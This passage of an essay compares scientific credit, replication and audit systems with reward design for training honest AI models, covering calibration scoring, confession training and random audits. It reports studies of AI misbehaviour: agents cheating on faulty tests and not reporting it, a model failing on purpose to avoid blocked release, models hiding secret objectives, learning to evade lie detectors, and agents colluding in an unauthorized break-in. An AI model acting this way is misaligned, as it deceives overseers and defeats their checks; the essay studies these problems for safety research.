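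Hu and colleagues measured the chance that at least one of k attempts is right, averaged over values of k up to 64. On problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a model with 7 billion parameters scored 0.131 before training. Ordinary training lowered this to 0.116, and training with the variety rule raised it to 0.160. On medical cases the rule made almost no difference (0.564, compared with 0.560). The researchers also counted how many of the methods people had used to solve 20 contest problems each model found. The model trained with the variety rule found more than the untrained one on four problems and the same number on the other 16. That test did not include a model with ordinary training, so it can't show how much of the gain came from the variety rule.

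The formula divides penalties as well as rewards, which is a flaw for anyone who wants true answers. If six attempts make the same mistake in the same way, each is penalized only a sixth as much as it would have been alone. This protects the errors a policy makes most consistently. Developers could avoid this by dividing only the rewards for right answers.

The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes some other methods that give a bonus for final answers the policy has rarely produced. These bonuses are closer to priority credit because they reward novelty itself. They are also riskier, because an invented answer can be as novel as a discovery, and without a reliable check the bonus rewards both. Rewarding variety makes sense for hard problems with an answer key, where it helps a policy find solutions it would otherwise miss, but it doesn't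 make the policy report what it believes. For the 65-year-old man who asks about aspirin, a developer might want several lines of reasoning but has no reason to reward an unusual recommendation.

### Paying critics for faults that a check confirms

The critic in the DeepMind debate experiment earned reward whenever the judge voted against the solver, and it learned to quibble. A developer could instead reward a critic only for faults that turn out to be real. Bottman and Oblomkov's experiments with buggy code came close to this, but they found that too high a reward for confirmed bugs makes a model report correct programs as buggy, so false alarms also need to be penalized.

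Rewarding checks regardless of what they find can produce careless checks, as the corrected simulation by Kohrt and colleagues shows. Journals in the simulation published every replication, whatever its result, for half the credit of a new finding. Laboratories took up replication until it made up nearly all their work, but selection favored careless replications because they were quicker to produce. Once standards had fallen far enough, careless new research earned even more credit, and laboratories went back to it. The simulation included no AI models, but the same selection would operate on critics rewarded for each critique they wrote.

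Rewarding a critic only for confirmed faults creates a different problem as the solver improves. A critic that finds 60 percent of errors earns 15 rewards when 25 solutions in 100 are wrong, but only about one when two are wrong. It then has little to learn from and may lose its skill just when the remaining errors are hardest to find. Developers can plant errors to keep the critic in practice, as medical journals did to test their reviewers. They know where the planted errors are, but these may be easier to spot than natural ones, so some of the reward should still depend on real mistakes.

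This is a promising way to reward critics when a fault can be demonstrated, such as a failing input, a wrong sum or a misquoted guideline. When no check can settle an objection, the developer is again rewarding critics for being persuasive.

### Changing a reward after a later check

*Priority of discovery in the life sciences* separates two steps in establishing priority, disclosure and validation. Disclosure happens on a specific date, while validation can take any length of time and often takes longest for the most novel discoveries. Much of Romero's complaint is that scientists receive credit after disclosure but before validation.

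A developer can wait for the second. If a thorough test of a program takes an hour, the developer can delay the reward until the test finishes. It may take a year to learn whether a forecast was right, and by then a newer model will probably have replaced the one that made it. The developer can still use the forecast, with a reward based on the outcome, to train the newer model.

When thorough checks are too expensive to run on every answer, developers can run them on a random sample. Barnett, Zardo and Graves (2018), in *Randomly auditing research labs could be an affordable way to improve research*, added audits to Smaldino and McElreath's simulation. Without audits, only 0.2 percent of the simulated communities avoided collapse. When auditors examined 1.94 percent of papers and closed the worst laboratories they found, 95 percent avoided it. But Barnett and colleagues assumed that auditors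 could see how often a laboratory was wrong, and most of the benefit came from their further assumption that audited laboratories and their close relatives would work harder afterward.

That second assumption is more plausible for a model than for laboratories, because every answer comes from the same policy and a correction to one can change them all. But common training algorithms can keep a correction from improving the other answers. Suppose a judge approves all eight answers to a question, and an audit later overturns one. In the ordinary version of the formula that Hu and colleagues use, the overturned answer gets a weight of −2.65 and each of the others gets +0.38. Dividing by σ cancels the size of the penalty, so these weights are the same whether it is 1 or 100, and a developer would gain nothing by copying the hundredfold penalty from the simulation. If the other seven answers are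 also wrong, training still makes them more likely.

Auditing all eight answers together avoids this. If three are right, only those three get a positive weight. If all eight are wrong, they get the same reward and the policy doesn't change, which is at least better than reinforcing seven wrong answers.

Developers can also use audits to correct the rewards that a faulty check gives to other answers. In experiments by Moya, Thornley and Lin, even partial audits reduced accepted errors, which is good evidence that revising rewards can work. Random audits seem worth doing wherever a slow check is much better than the fast one. Developers choose which answers to audit after the policy has produced them, so the policy can't tell which ones to be careful with.

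### Copies of one model

When a system attempts a problem many times, the attempts usually come from copies of one model that share a single objective. Most of what priority does for scientists is then unnecessary. Copies have no careers that depend on credit. They also have no reason to hide unfinished work from each other, unless the developer gives them one by rewarding each copy for finishing first.

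In training, such a reward would strengthen whatever made the winning attempt different. It can't favor one copy of the model over another, because all the copies run on the same weights. If two attempts used the same method, the difference was probably luck or haste, and Hill and Stein's research on proteins suggests that rewarding haste is a bad idea.

Spreading effort over rival approaches is still useful. Copies that work separately tend to try the same thing, since the same probabilities produce every attempt. But developers don't need credit to spread them out. Kitcher compared the choices of his ambitious chemists with those a "philosopher-monarch" would make with complete control over the scientific workforce. A developer has nearly that much control over copies of a model. *The Road Less Traveled* (2025) uses some of that control by having the model draft a series of methods and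 then write solutions guided by them. This preserved more variety than sampling solutions separately, and it restored variety to policies that had settled on one approach.

Assigning work directly can also do better than relying on ambition. If approach B had only a 0.10 chance of success, an ambitious third scientist would expect 0.075 from it and stay on A. A developer with three copies would send one to B, because the chance that at least one succeeds is 55 percent with that split and 54 percent with all three on A.

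## Rewarding honesty separately from results

A scientist who finds no effect may have worked as carefully as one who finds an effect, but she has less chance of publishing. *Implementing open science and reproducible research practices in mental health research* reports that 98 percent of antidepressant trials with positive results are published, compared with 48 percent of those with negative results. The Association for Psychological Science's *Are Psychological Scientists Overvaluing Significance?* describes a 2025 experiment in which researchers thought colleagues would be less likely to submit, read or cite a study whose results were not significant. So a scientist with a null result has a reason to leave it unpublished, or to keep analyzing the data until an effect appears.

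Developers create a similar incentive when they reward a model only for success, because a model that admits doubt or failure earns no more than one that bluffs.

### Accepting studies before the results exist

Some journals now decide whether to publish a study before anyone has collected the data. Suppose a psychologist wants to know whether chewing gum improves memory. She submits her question, methods and planned analysis, and reviewers can ask for changes. If the journal accepts the plan, it promises to publish the finished paper, called a registered report, even if gum has no effect. She has to follow the plan, though she can add other analyses if she labels them as unplanned. The journal *Cortex* launched the format in 2013, and more than 300 journals have adopted it, according to *Practical routes to preregistration*.

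In *An Excess of Positive Results*, Anne Scheel and colleagues looked at the first hypothesis in each of 71 registered reports in psychology and in a random sample of 152 ordinary papers. The results supported that hypothesis in 96 percent of the ordinary papers but only 44 percent of the registered reports.

Some of that difference may arise because researchers choose when to use the format. They may prefer it for risky ideas or for repeating findings they already doubt, and those hypotheses would fail more often in any format. O'Mahony (2023), in *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, made a closer comparison by matching each registered report with two ordinary papers from the same journal and period. Among papers that stated hypotheses, the results at least partly supported an average of 46 percent of the hypotheses in registered reports and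 78 percent in ordinary papers. Matching by journal and date can't show that the hypotheses were equally risky, and O'Mahony does not claim to have settled the cause of the difference.

A parapsychology journal tried advance registration decades before *Cortex* did. *Registered reports* found that 28.4 percent of the statistical tests in the journal's ordinary papers were significant, compared with 8.4 percent in its registered ones. If there is no extrasensory perception, all these hypotheses were false, so the gap can't be due to researchers registering the riskier ones. About 5 percent of the tests should then have been significant by chance, which is within the margin of error for the registered papers and far below the figure for the others. However, more careful researchers may have been more willing to register.

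The format combines a fixed plan with a promise to publish, and the promise seems to matter. *Preregistration in practice* cites two comparisons that included all studies with a plan fixed in advance, even those no journal had promised to publish. The gaps in positive results were smaller, at 64 versus 79 percent and 48 versus 66 percent. This is only weak evidence, because the samples also differ in other ways.

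Registered reports don't appear to be duller than ordinary papers. In a study described in *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability*, 353 researchers compared the two on similar topics and rated registered reports as much more rigorous and equally novel. But the format can't stop an author from inventing data. O'Mahony also found that registered reports stated their hypotheses no more clearly than ordinary papers did, which leaves authors some room to interpret a failure as a success.

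A journal can promise to publish a study because reviewers can judge its plan without knowing the result. Developers could reward a model's plan in the same way, but the reward would then depend on a judge's opinion of the plan. The more useful lesson for training is that a model should not lose reward for honestly reporting failure or doubt.

### Scoring that stops paying for guesses

Language models often confidently state falsehoods when they don't know something. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked a model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

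Kalai and colleagues explain that some factual errors are to be expected when a model first learns from text. A model can learn to spell because spelling has patterns, but it can't work out a person's birthday from his name. They prove that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, a model with only this first training should be expected to get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach it to say "I don't know" instead, but they argue that it often doesn't, because developers optimize models for tests on which guessing scores better than admitting uncertainty.

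Suppose two models each know the answers to 70 of 100 questions. The first says "I don't know" to the remaining 30, while the second guesses and gets three right. A test that gives one point for a right answer and nothing otherwise scores the honest model at 70 and the guesser at 73. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance.

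Their remedy is to choose a confidence threshold t, such as 0.75, and tell the model what it is. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns zero, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. A model that has probability p of being right can expect

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points from answering, which is more than zero only when p is greater than t. At t = 0.75, the penalty is 3. A model that is 60 percent sure expects 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so it should abstain, while one that is 90 percent sure expects 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = +0.6 and should answer. On the test of 100 questions, the honest model still scores 70, but the guesser falls to −8.

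Some school examinations have long used penalties like this, including earlier versions of the SAT. Kalai and colleagues' main addition is to state the threshold in each question's instructions. Without a stated threshold, a cautious model would score better under some penalties and a bold one under others. Stating it lets the same model be careful about drug doses and still make its best guess in a pub quiz. But the model has to apply the threshold it is given, and it may abstain without doing so, as *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) points out in its title.

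Developers can create the same incentive without negative scores by giving t points for "I don't know" and none for a wrong answer. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) added a reward for abstaining to training with verifiable rewards. Moderate abstention rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models.

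A high reward for abstaining can also stop a model from learning. If the model solves a kind of problem one time in five, it earns more by abstaining than by trying, so it may stop trying and get no practice. Developers could start with a low reward for abstaining and raise it as the model improves.

The rule also depends on somebody recognizing wrong answers. Suppose the judge accepts half of them. The model that is 60 percent sure now has an 80 percent chance of approval, so its expected score for answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = +0.2, and it goes back to guessing. Penalties for wrong answers are therefore a good idea wherever there is an answer key, and they are easy to adopt there. They are much less reliable when the judge is easily impressed.

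### Scoring stated confidence

"I don't know" hides the difference between a model that has no idea and one that is 70 percent sure. Developers can ask for a number instead and score it with the Brier score, which weather forecasters have used since the 1950s. If q is the model's stated confidence, and a is 1 when its answer is right and 0 when it is wrong, the score is

(q − a)²,

and lower is better. If the answer has probability p of being right, the average score is

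p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The model controls only q, and the total is lowest when q = p. A model that is 60 percent sure averages 0.24 if it says so and 0.33 if it says 90 percent.

Squaring matters because if the penalty were the distance between q and a, the model would learn to exaggerate. The same model would average a penalty of 0.48 for reporting 60 percent and 0.40 for reporting 100 percent. A scoring rule that makes honest confidence the best choice is called proper. The logarithmic score used in peer prediction is also proper.

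The Brier score discourages withholding information as well as exaggeration. The calibrated model that could predict which patients aspirin would help, but gives "30 percent" for every patient, averages 0.21. If it gave 100 percent for those patients and 0 percent for the rest, it would score zero, the best possible score.

On its own, though, the Brier score gives a perfect score to a model that deliberately gives a wrong answer and states 0 percent confidence. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) fixes this by subtracting the Brier score from the usual point for a right answer. With honest confidence, the average reward is p², where p is the probability that the answer is right, so the model gets the highest average reward by giving its best answer and stating how sure it is. The paper shows that this doesn't work with every proper scoring rule. If the logarithmic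 penalty were subtracted instead, a model that was 60 percent sure would average −0.07 for an honest answer and zero for deliberate nonsense at 0 percent confidence.

The researchers trained a model with 7 billion parameters on questions about short passages, after removing some of the passages it needed to answer them. To measure calibration, they sorted answers into ten groups by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy.

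| | Accuracy, same kind of question | Calibration error | Accuracy, six other question sets | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 53 points | 53.3% | 40 points |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 37 points | 53.9% | 46 points |
| Right answers minus Brier score | 62.1% | 3 points | 56.2% | 21 points |

On familiar questions, the new reward nearly eliminated the calibration error and lowered accuracy by about one point. On unfamiliar questions, ordinary training made the model more overconfident than it had been at the start, while the new reward roughly halved the original error, to 21 points. That is still large, because an answer given with 90 percent confidence could have only a 69 percent chance of being right.

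Work in 2026 suggests transfer to new subjects remains difficult. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) trained a similar model on trivia with a reward based only on the Brier score. The model's calibration error was about 16 points on trivia and 33 on school mathematics. *RL-ARC* (2026) starts from the reward of Damani and colleagues but also uses confidence the model expresses during its reasoning.

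Calibration training, like the penalty for guessing, depends on a reliable answer key. If a judge who accepts half of all wrong answers replaces the key, a model that is 60 percent sure gets the highest average reward by stating 80 percent. It learns to report how likely the judge is to accept its answer. With a reliable key, calibration training is one of the best-supported methods for training honesty, because the mathematics shows what the reward encourages and models learned it in experiments. Developers should train on many subjects and test on others before trusting a model's stated confidence.

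### A second answer that is rewarded only for honesty

A model can give a right answer with well-calibrated confidence and still not disclose how it got there. *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave agents from 44 model versions tasks in which the tests conflicted with the instructions, so an agent could cheat by satisfying the faulty test. Agents that did not cheat mentioned the conflict in about 83 percent of their final reports, compared with about 51 percent for agents that cheated. In recent models, agents that do not cheat mention the conflict more often, but a user can't count on a cheating agent to do so.

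OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way of training models to do so:

1. The model does a task and gives its main answer, which developers reward in the usual way.
2. A further message asks for a confession. The model lists the explicit and implicit instructions it should have followed, says with evidence whether it met each one, and notes any doubts or difficult decisions.
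3. A judge model scores the confession for accuracy and completeness.
4. That score changes how the model writes confessions. It has no effect on the reward for the main answer.

A model that cheats on a programming test keeps its reward for passing and can get another for admitting that it cheated. The second reward doesn't encourage the model to cheat so that it has something to confess, because that reward reinforces only the text of the confession. According to the ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, the researchers used confession training a quarter of the time, on different examples from the ordinary training.

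OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and then tested it on unfamiliar tasks designed to provoke cheating, made-up facts, disobedience and scheming. On average, the model misbehaved and failed to confess in 4.4 percent of all cases. The share of its misbehavior that it failed to admit depends on how often it misbehaved. That share would be 11 percent if it misbehaved in 40 tests out of 100, and 44 percent if it misbehaved in only ten.

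Nearly all of the missing confessions came from confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model had not noticed its mistake. This is encouraging about the model's honesty, but it also means that confessions can't reveal errors the model sincerely believes, such as the old advice about aspirin.

In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared confessions before and after a newer round of training. Training made little difference when the model had behaved well, but when it had misbehaved, it became more likely to say plainly that it had failed an instruction, where before it might have said it was unsure. Results worsened on one test, in which the researchers told the model that OpenAI would not release it if it scored above 50 percent, which tempted it to fail on purpose. After training, the model often admitted giving wrong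 answers but did not say why. Barak and colleagues call most of these cases borderline, but a developer would most want to know the motive.

It isn't clear that the training made the model more honest. GPT-5 Thinking already confessed fairly well when asked, and the researchers found no deliberate omissions in its confessions before training either. The model may mainly have learned to write more thorough reports. Thorough reports are still useful, but this result doesn't show that confession training would work on a model that deliberately hides things.

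Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, tested whether training a model to admit wrong answers would also make it admit to hidden objectives. They trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations in which it answered a school-level question, wrongly half the time, and then truthfully said whether its answer was correct. They then gave the original and trained models ordinary tasks with secret objectives, such as choosing only American Airlines, however expensive, when booking flights for a group, and told them not to reveal these. When asked whether it had a hidden objective, the original model always denied it. The trained model nearly always admitted it, and almost never claimed to have one when it didn't. It also pursued the secret objectives as successfully as the original model. However, these objectives came from written instructions, and a model might be less able to report one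 it had picked up in training.

### Does honesty need its own channel?

Asking for a second report is not enough by itself. *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied* (2026) studied a single scenario, in which researchers asked a model to fill in, while writing its answer, a separate record of what it had done. They had not trained the model to do this, and the record mirrored the answer.

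A model may carry its dishonest habits into a separately trained channel. Researchers at Anthropic trained models to be honest in a special block of text, but the models repeated lies there that they had learned to tell elsewhere. Training the model to be more honest in ordinary conversation worked at least as well. OpenAI's training was different enough that this result doesn't refute its confessions method, but nobody has yet shown that the separate channel accounts for the method's success.

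*Split Personality Training* (2026) separates honest reporting from the main answer more strictly than confession training does. It trains the honest reporter as an add-on that is switched off while the model writes its main answer, so the reporter's training cannot change that answer. Confession training adjusts the same weights that produce both the answer and the confession.

### Is the truth easier to tell?

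The confession's judge is also a model, so the policy could learn to deceive it as it deceives the judge of its main answers. Barak and colleagues think this is less likely because telling the truth is usually easier than lying.

Suppose a model faces a hard programming problem. A real solution has a 10 percent chance of passing the tests and a trick has a 50 percent chance, so the trick earns more. If the model uses the trick, it then has to confess or deny it to the second judge. Confessing earns more as long as the judge accepts true confessions more often than false denials. If a denial would fool the judge half the time, for example, the judge has to accept an honest confession more than half the time. That shouldn't be hard, because a model that used a trick can point to the line where it did so.

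They tested this with a judge that was bad at counting. The task was to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model learned to put "(12)" after a sentence whatever its length, and the judge increasingly accepted these labels. One letter opened with an 11-word sentence labeled as 12. The same judge scored the confessions, yet they became more accurate during training, eventually reporting nearly every failure. Even a poor judge can check a confession that identifies which sentence is too short.

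A smaller reproduction by an independent researcher, abhishuoza, found that training also made an 8-billion-parameter model's confessions more honest. They remained honest when the instructions mentioned a reviewer who liked confident answers, but when the instructions ordered the model to claim full compliance, only about 3 percent of its confessions about failed answers were honest. Most false confessions from untrained models disappeared when the prompt made the models number every word before reporting, which suggests they had failed to check rather than lied. The reproduction scored confessions against true word counts, so it doesn't show what happens with a judge that makes mistakes.

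The argument is convincing for faults like these, which are easy to demonstrate, but weaker for others. A model can write "I followed every instruction" as easily as "I did not", and a false denial can look exactly like a true one. Suppose a model tells the 65-year-old man about the benefits of aspirin but leaves out the risk of bleeding because he seemed to want encouragement. In its confession, it could say that it kept the answer short to make it readable. A judge might accept that explanation 95 percent of the time and an honest one 97 percent. Honesty would still earn more, but noise in the judge's scores could hide such a small difference.

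A judge that accepts every admission is also a problem, because it would reward a model for confessing to faults it didn't have. Developers can test the judge on answers with planted faults and answers they know to be sound, and measure how often it accepts true and false confessions.

### When a model can fool the judge

If false denials succeed more often than true confessions, training will make the model better at denying. *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025) studied a related method, in which developers use a lie detector during training. It found that models could become either more honest or better at evading the detector. They became more honest when the detector caught a high share of lies and training kept them close to their original behavior.

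Good lie detectors are hard to build. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on lies that models had told. On unfamiliar kinds of lies, the detectors hardly did better than a model that was only told to look for lies, and larger models with such instructions often beat them. So a judge that catches cheating in programming may miss a misleading medical answer, and its accuracy on familiar tests would not reveal this.

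OpenAI found that failed confessions came mostly from confusion, but that may also be less true of later models than of those from 2025. *'Be Transparent Only If Asked'* (Pearl, 2026) reports on six kinds of misbehavior that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026, including models telling future instances of themselves to lie. These cases make it harder to assume that a model will hide things only by accident, though none of them was a failed confession.

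### What an admission costs

Scientists who admit a mistake usually lose something. A retraction takes away a publication that may have taken years of work, and some authors resist it to the end, as those of the arsenic paper did. The loss of reputation may be smaller than they fear. In 2013 Susan Feng Lu and colleagues found that after a retraction, citations to the authors' earlier papers fell by about 7 percent a year compared with similar papers. There was no such drop when the authors had reported the error themselves, though they still lost the retracted paper. Their mistakes may have been more innocent, so the comparison doesn't prove that reporting the error protected their reputations.

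Confession training removes that penalty for admitting a fault, since the model keeps whatever reward its main answer earned. If journals let authors keep full credit for retracted papers, authors would have less reason to check their work before publication. Confession training has the same problem. A trick that fools the judge of the main answer still earns its reward, so the model keeps learning the trick even as it learns to admit it. OpenAI acknowledges that confessions reveal misbehavior but do not prevent it.

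Deducting reward from the main answer whenever the model confesses would again give it a reason to hide its bad behavior. As the ML Safety Newsletter points out, using confessions to train away bad behavior favors models that behave well and confess, but it also favors models that behave badly and don't confess. A developer that trains several models and releases the one that confesses to the least bad behavior creates a milder version of the same pressure.

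Developers can act on a confession without penalizing the answer it describes. If a model admits that it passed a test by memorizing the expected outputs, developers can replace the test for all models. Future models will then get no reward for memorizing those outputs, whether or not they would have confessed to it. Confession training is worth using as a source of leads about faulty tests and ambiguous instructions, but the evidence doesn't yet justify treating a confession that reports no problems as proof that nothing went wrong.

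## Reputation, motives and sanctions that training lacks

A scientist who signs a false report risks her reputation, her job and her colleagues' trust. The only penalty for a model that writes a false confession is some lost reward if a judge catches it during training, and there is no penalty after training. Witnessing, replication and criticism all developed among people who faced risks like the scientist's, so a developer who copies these practices needs to know how much they depended on those risks.

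### A name that can be lost

Boyle's witnesses were useful only if people believed them, and Shapin argues that in seventeenth-century England this depended heavily on social position. A gentleman had his own income, so nobody could say that he testified for money. A technician worked for wages and might say what his employer wanted, and a merchant might be looking for a profit. Denis Papin, one of Boyle's assistants, ran many of the air-pump trials, wrote them up and drew some of the conclusions, but Boyle was the author and answered for the results. When the Royal Society wanted to transfuse sheep's blood into a man in 1667, it chose Arthur Coga, who was poor and possibly mad but was also a Cambridge graduate, so the Society could believe his account of how he felt.

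A gentleman also had a reputation to defend. *The pharmakon of 'If'* (Wintroub, 2019) describes calling a gentleman a liar as one of the gravest insults possible. This made lying risky, but also accusing anyone of it. In 1667 a fellow of the Society dismissed a report by physicians in Danzig. Henry Oldenburg, the Society's secretary, took him aside and asked how he would like it if the physicians publicly called one of his own experiments false.

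Shapin's account set off a bitter exchange among historians. *Schuster and Taylor vs Shapin on the ‘Origin of Modern Science’* (Schuster, 2020) objects that trust in a gentleman's word explains little about which claims scientists accepted. Gentlemen disagreed about religion, politics and nature, so a listener still had to decide which gentleman was right. Schuster thinks Boyle mostly accepted reports that fitted his theory of matter and rejected those that did not. He also cites research by Alan Taylor showing that the Society routinely repeated experiments before accepting their results, which would have been unnecessary if a gentleman's word had been enough.

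Schuster gives the example of a project begun in 1679, in which Robert Hooke melted metals together to show that they penetrate each other and so take up less room. A mixture of tin and lead turned out less dense than his theory required. Hooke remarked that the result challenged Archimedes, meaning that it could not be right, and the fellows agreed. They could reject the result on theoretical grounds without doubting anyone's honesty.

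Schuster's objections limit Shapin's claim but don't refute it. Reputation gives a witness a reason to report what he saw, while expertise and retesting help others judge whether he understood it. So a model without a reputation lacks something that supports honesty more than accuracy.

Users can learn that a named model version is unreliable, but thousands of copies answer under that name at once, and the developer may replace them all within months. Törnberg therefore wants to hold the people or organizations that operate AI agents accountable, using records of what each agent did and which model it ran on. This is a sensible substitute, since a company can lose customers and lawsuits, which gives it a reason to want honest models. But the company still has to find a reward that produces them.

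A thousand tests of one copy of a model are evidence about every other copy in similar conditions. This is an advantage over human reputation, since we can infer little about one chemist's honesty from another's.

### How rarely science catches fraud

Fear for a reputation deters fraud only if fraud is likely to be discovered. Fanelli (2009), in *How Many Scientists Fabricate and Falsify Research?*, combined surveys in which scientists reported their own conduct. About 2 percent admitted to having fabricated, falsified or modified data at least once, and up to a third admitted to other questionable practices. The true figures may be higher. *Why Has the Number of Scientific Retractions Increased?* (2013) cites an anonymous survey of 2,000 psychologists in which 1.7 percent admitted to falsifying data, but an estimated 9 percent had done so.

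Official findings of misconduct are much rarer. The US Office of Research Integrity, which oversees misconduct investigations in federally funded health research, identified 228 cases from 1994 to 2012, or about 12 a year. Two percent of just 100,000 scientists would be 2,000 people.

Detection depends on what the checker can see. An editor at the journal *Anaesthesia* examined 526 clinical trials submitted to it between 2017 and 2020. He found false data in 44 percent of the trials for which he had each patient's data, but in only 2 percent of the others. The first group was not a random sample, so the 44 percent does not measure how common fraud is. But the contrast suggests that a summary table can hide problems visible in the underlying data.

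Some fraud is also organized by paper mills, businesses that fabricate manuscripts and sell them to researchers. Scancar, Byrne and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research*, trained a language model to recognize titles and abstracts that resemble those of known paper-mill papers. The model flagged 261,245 of about 2.6 million cancer papers, or 9.9 percent. A database of retractions attributed only 2,270 papers in the same literature to paper mills.

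A flag indicates a statistical resemblance and does not prove misconduct. Scancar and colleagues took their examples of genuine research from leading journals, Nordic institutions and highly cited Taiwanese papers, so it is hard to know how often the model wrongly flags ordinary papers. If that rate were 4 percent, about 100,000 of the flags would be false. Even then, journals would have retracted fewer than 2 percent of the remaining flagged papers.

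Journals have become more active in retracting papers. They retracted more than 10,000 in 2023 and about 5,000 in 2024, according to *Can I trust this paper?* (2025). But retraction is slow. *Retractions of publications on central nervous system tumors* (2026) found that papers retracted for misconduct had typically been in print for 849 days, which gives other researchers more than two years to build on them.

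The penalties for retraction vary. *The career effects of scandal* (Azoulay, Bonatti and Krieger, 2017) found that after a retraction, citations to a scientist's earlier papers fell by 10 percent on average, compared with those of similar scientists. An earlier version of the study, *The Career Effects of Scandal* (2015), found that eminent scientists lost more than others, but only when the cause was fraud or misconduct. Repeat offenders may lose much more. *Retracted Randomized Clinical Trials From Superretractors and Top-Cited Scientists With Multiple Retractions* (2026) reports that several authors with many retractions ranked among the most cited scientists over their whole careers, but only a minority still did in the latest year.

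### Penalties that no career could bear

A university can dismiss a researcher for cheating only once, and it needs strong evidence to do so. AI developers can penalize an answer as heavily as they like, and they can audit a random sample of answers.

Suppose a lie earns 1 point more than an honest answer, and the developer audits 2 percent of answers with a check that never makes mistakes. A penalty of P points for each lie caught reduces a lying policy's reward by an average of 0.02P points per lie, so lying earns less than honesty once P is above 50.

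Real audits make two kinds of mistake. Let a be the share of answers audited, d the share of audited lies that the check catches, and f the share of audited honest answers that it wrongly penalizes. Honesty earns more on average when

aP(d − f) > 1.

With a at 2 percent, the penalty has to exceed these values:

| Lies caught (d) | Honest answers penalized (f) | Penalty needed | Average loss per honest answer at that penalty |
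|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 50 | 0 |
| 50% | 0% | 100 | 0 |
| 100% | 20% | 62.5 | 0.25 |
| 50% | 20% | 167 | 0.67 |
| 20% | 20% | No penalty works | – |

If the audit misses half the lies, doubling the penalty makes up for it. Penalizing honest answers does more damage than missing lies. At the smallest penalty that deters lying, an honest answer loses f/(d − f) points on average, however many answers the developer audits. In the fourth row, that is 0.67 points. If "I don't know" is never penalized and an honest answer would otherwise earn only half a point more, the policy will learn to say "I don't know" even when it knows the answer.

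Honest mistakes are the most likely reason for f to be high. An audit that compares answers with the facts would penalize both a model that lies and one that sincerely gives the old advice about aspirin. To distinguish lies from honest mistakes, the auditor also needs evidence of what the model believes, such as its answers to neutral questions on the same subject.

Rare, heavy penalties also make training erratic. If a batch contains 100 lies, there is a 13 percent chance that the audit misses them all, in which case training on that batch makes lying more common. In common training algorithms, rescaling the rewards can also entirely cancel the effect of a penalty's size.

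Developers can avoid both problems by training only on the answers they have audited. If the check is perfect, any penalty above 1 point is then enough. This means discarding the other 98 percent of answers, but the model can easily produce more. No journal could ask scientists to give up credit for 49 of every 50 papers. Where a good check exists, training only on audited answers is probably a stronger deterrent than anything science has.

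### One authority behind every reward

Scientists work for many employers and apply to many funders, so someone who fails to convince one can try another. Rosemary Redfield did not need permission from NASA or *Science* to test the claim about arsenic in DNA.

The Soviet Union shows what can happen without such alternatives. In 1948 the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who rejected genetics, won Stalin's support for suppressing it. Geneticists lost their posts, and Soviet universities taught Lysenko's theories until the mid-1960s. Geneticists in other countries kept working, so the mistake did not spread to the whole field.

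Having many authorities also helps bad work get published. Scancar and colleagues note that paper mills may submit a manuscript to several journals at once until one accepts it. If each of five journals independently has a 20 percent chance of accepting a fake, the chance that at least one does is 67 percent. A developer with five judges can require all of them to approve an answer. If each judge independently has a 20 percent chance of approving a bad answer, the chance that all five do is 0.03 percent. But if each has an 80 percent chance of approving a good answer, the chance that all five do is only 33 percent. Judges that share errors would also approve many more bad answers.

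In training, one developer usually controls the policy, the critic and the judge. If the developer instructs the judge to prefer reassuring medical answers, the policy earns reward for giving them, and the critic earns reward for objections that this judge accepts. Adding judges does not help if they all have the same instructions. Competing developers offer users a choice of finished models, but they cannot correct the rewards a rival uses in training.

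A developer can give up some of this control. For example, it could let an outside group choose the audit questions, keep them secret, and overturn the judge's verdicts. This would not reproduce the variety of science, because the developer could still ignore the group or end the arrangement. But at least someone without a stake in the judge's instructions would be looking for mistakes in them.

### Seven principles for AI institutions

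Even separate agents can cooperate against the people in charge. Törnberg recounts that in July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to communicate, and many joined an unauthorized break-in at another company.

People collude too. At the journal *PLOS ONE*, 45 editors with unusual records made up 0.25 percent of all editors but handled 30 percent of the papers that the journal later retracted. Some of them sent most of their own papers to one another. In science, outsiders can notice such patterns years later, but collusion in training can change a model's policy before anyone investigates.

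Törnberg draws seven principles for institutions of AI agents from research on how people cooperate and produce knowledge. He illustrates them with AI agents that carry out scientific research:

| Principle | Example |
|---|---|
| Reciprocal contributions | Operators earn the right to submit papers by having their agents review others' work |
| Accountable authority | Editors keep their powers only if they perform well, and authors can appeal |
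| Separate functions | Reviewers judge whether a finding is sound, apart from how much attention it deserves |
| Independent perspectives | Reviewers come from different operators and model families |
| Criticism and correction | Replications and challenges earn credit, and published claims stay open to revision |
| Human direction | People set the goals and acceptable risks, and agents choose the methods |
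| Learning and adaptation | Researchers compare rules in experiments and revise them |

He warns against assuming that arrangements from human society will work for AI agents, which may respond to incentives in unfamiliar ways. Agents could earn reviewing credits by writing superficial reviews or colluding, and rewarding editors for past performance could encourage conformity. Public records might help agents coordinate as well as helping people supervise them.

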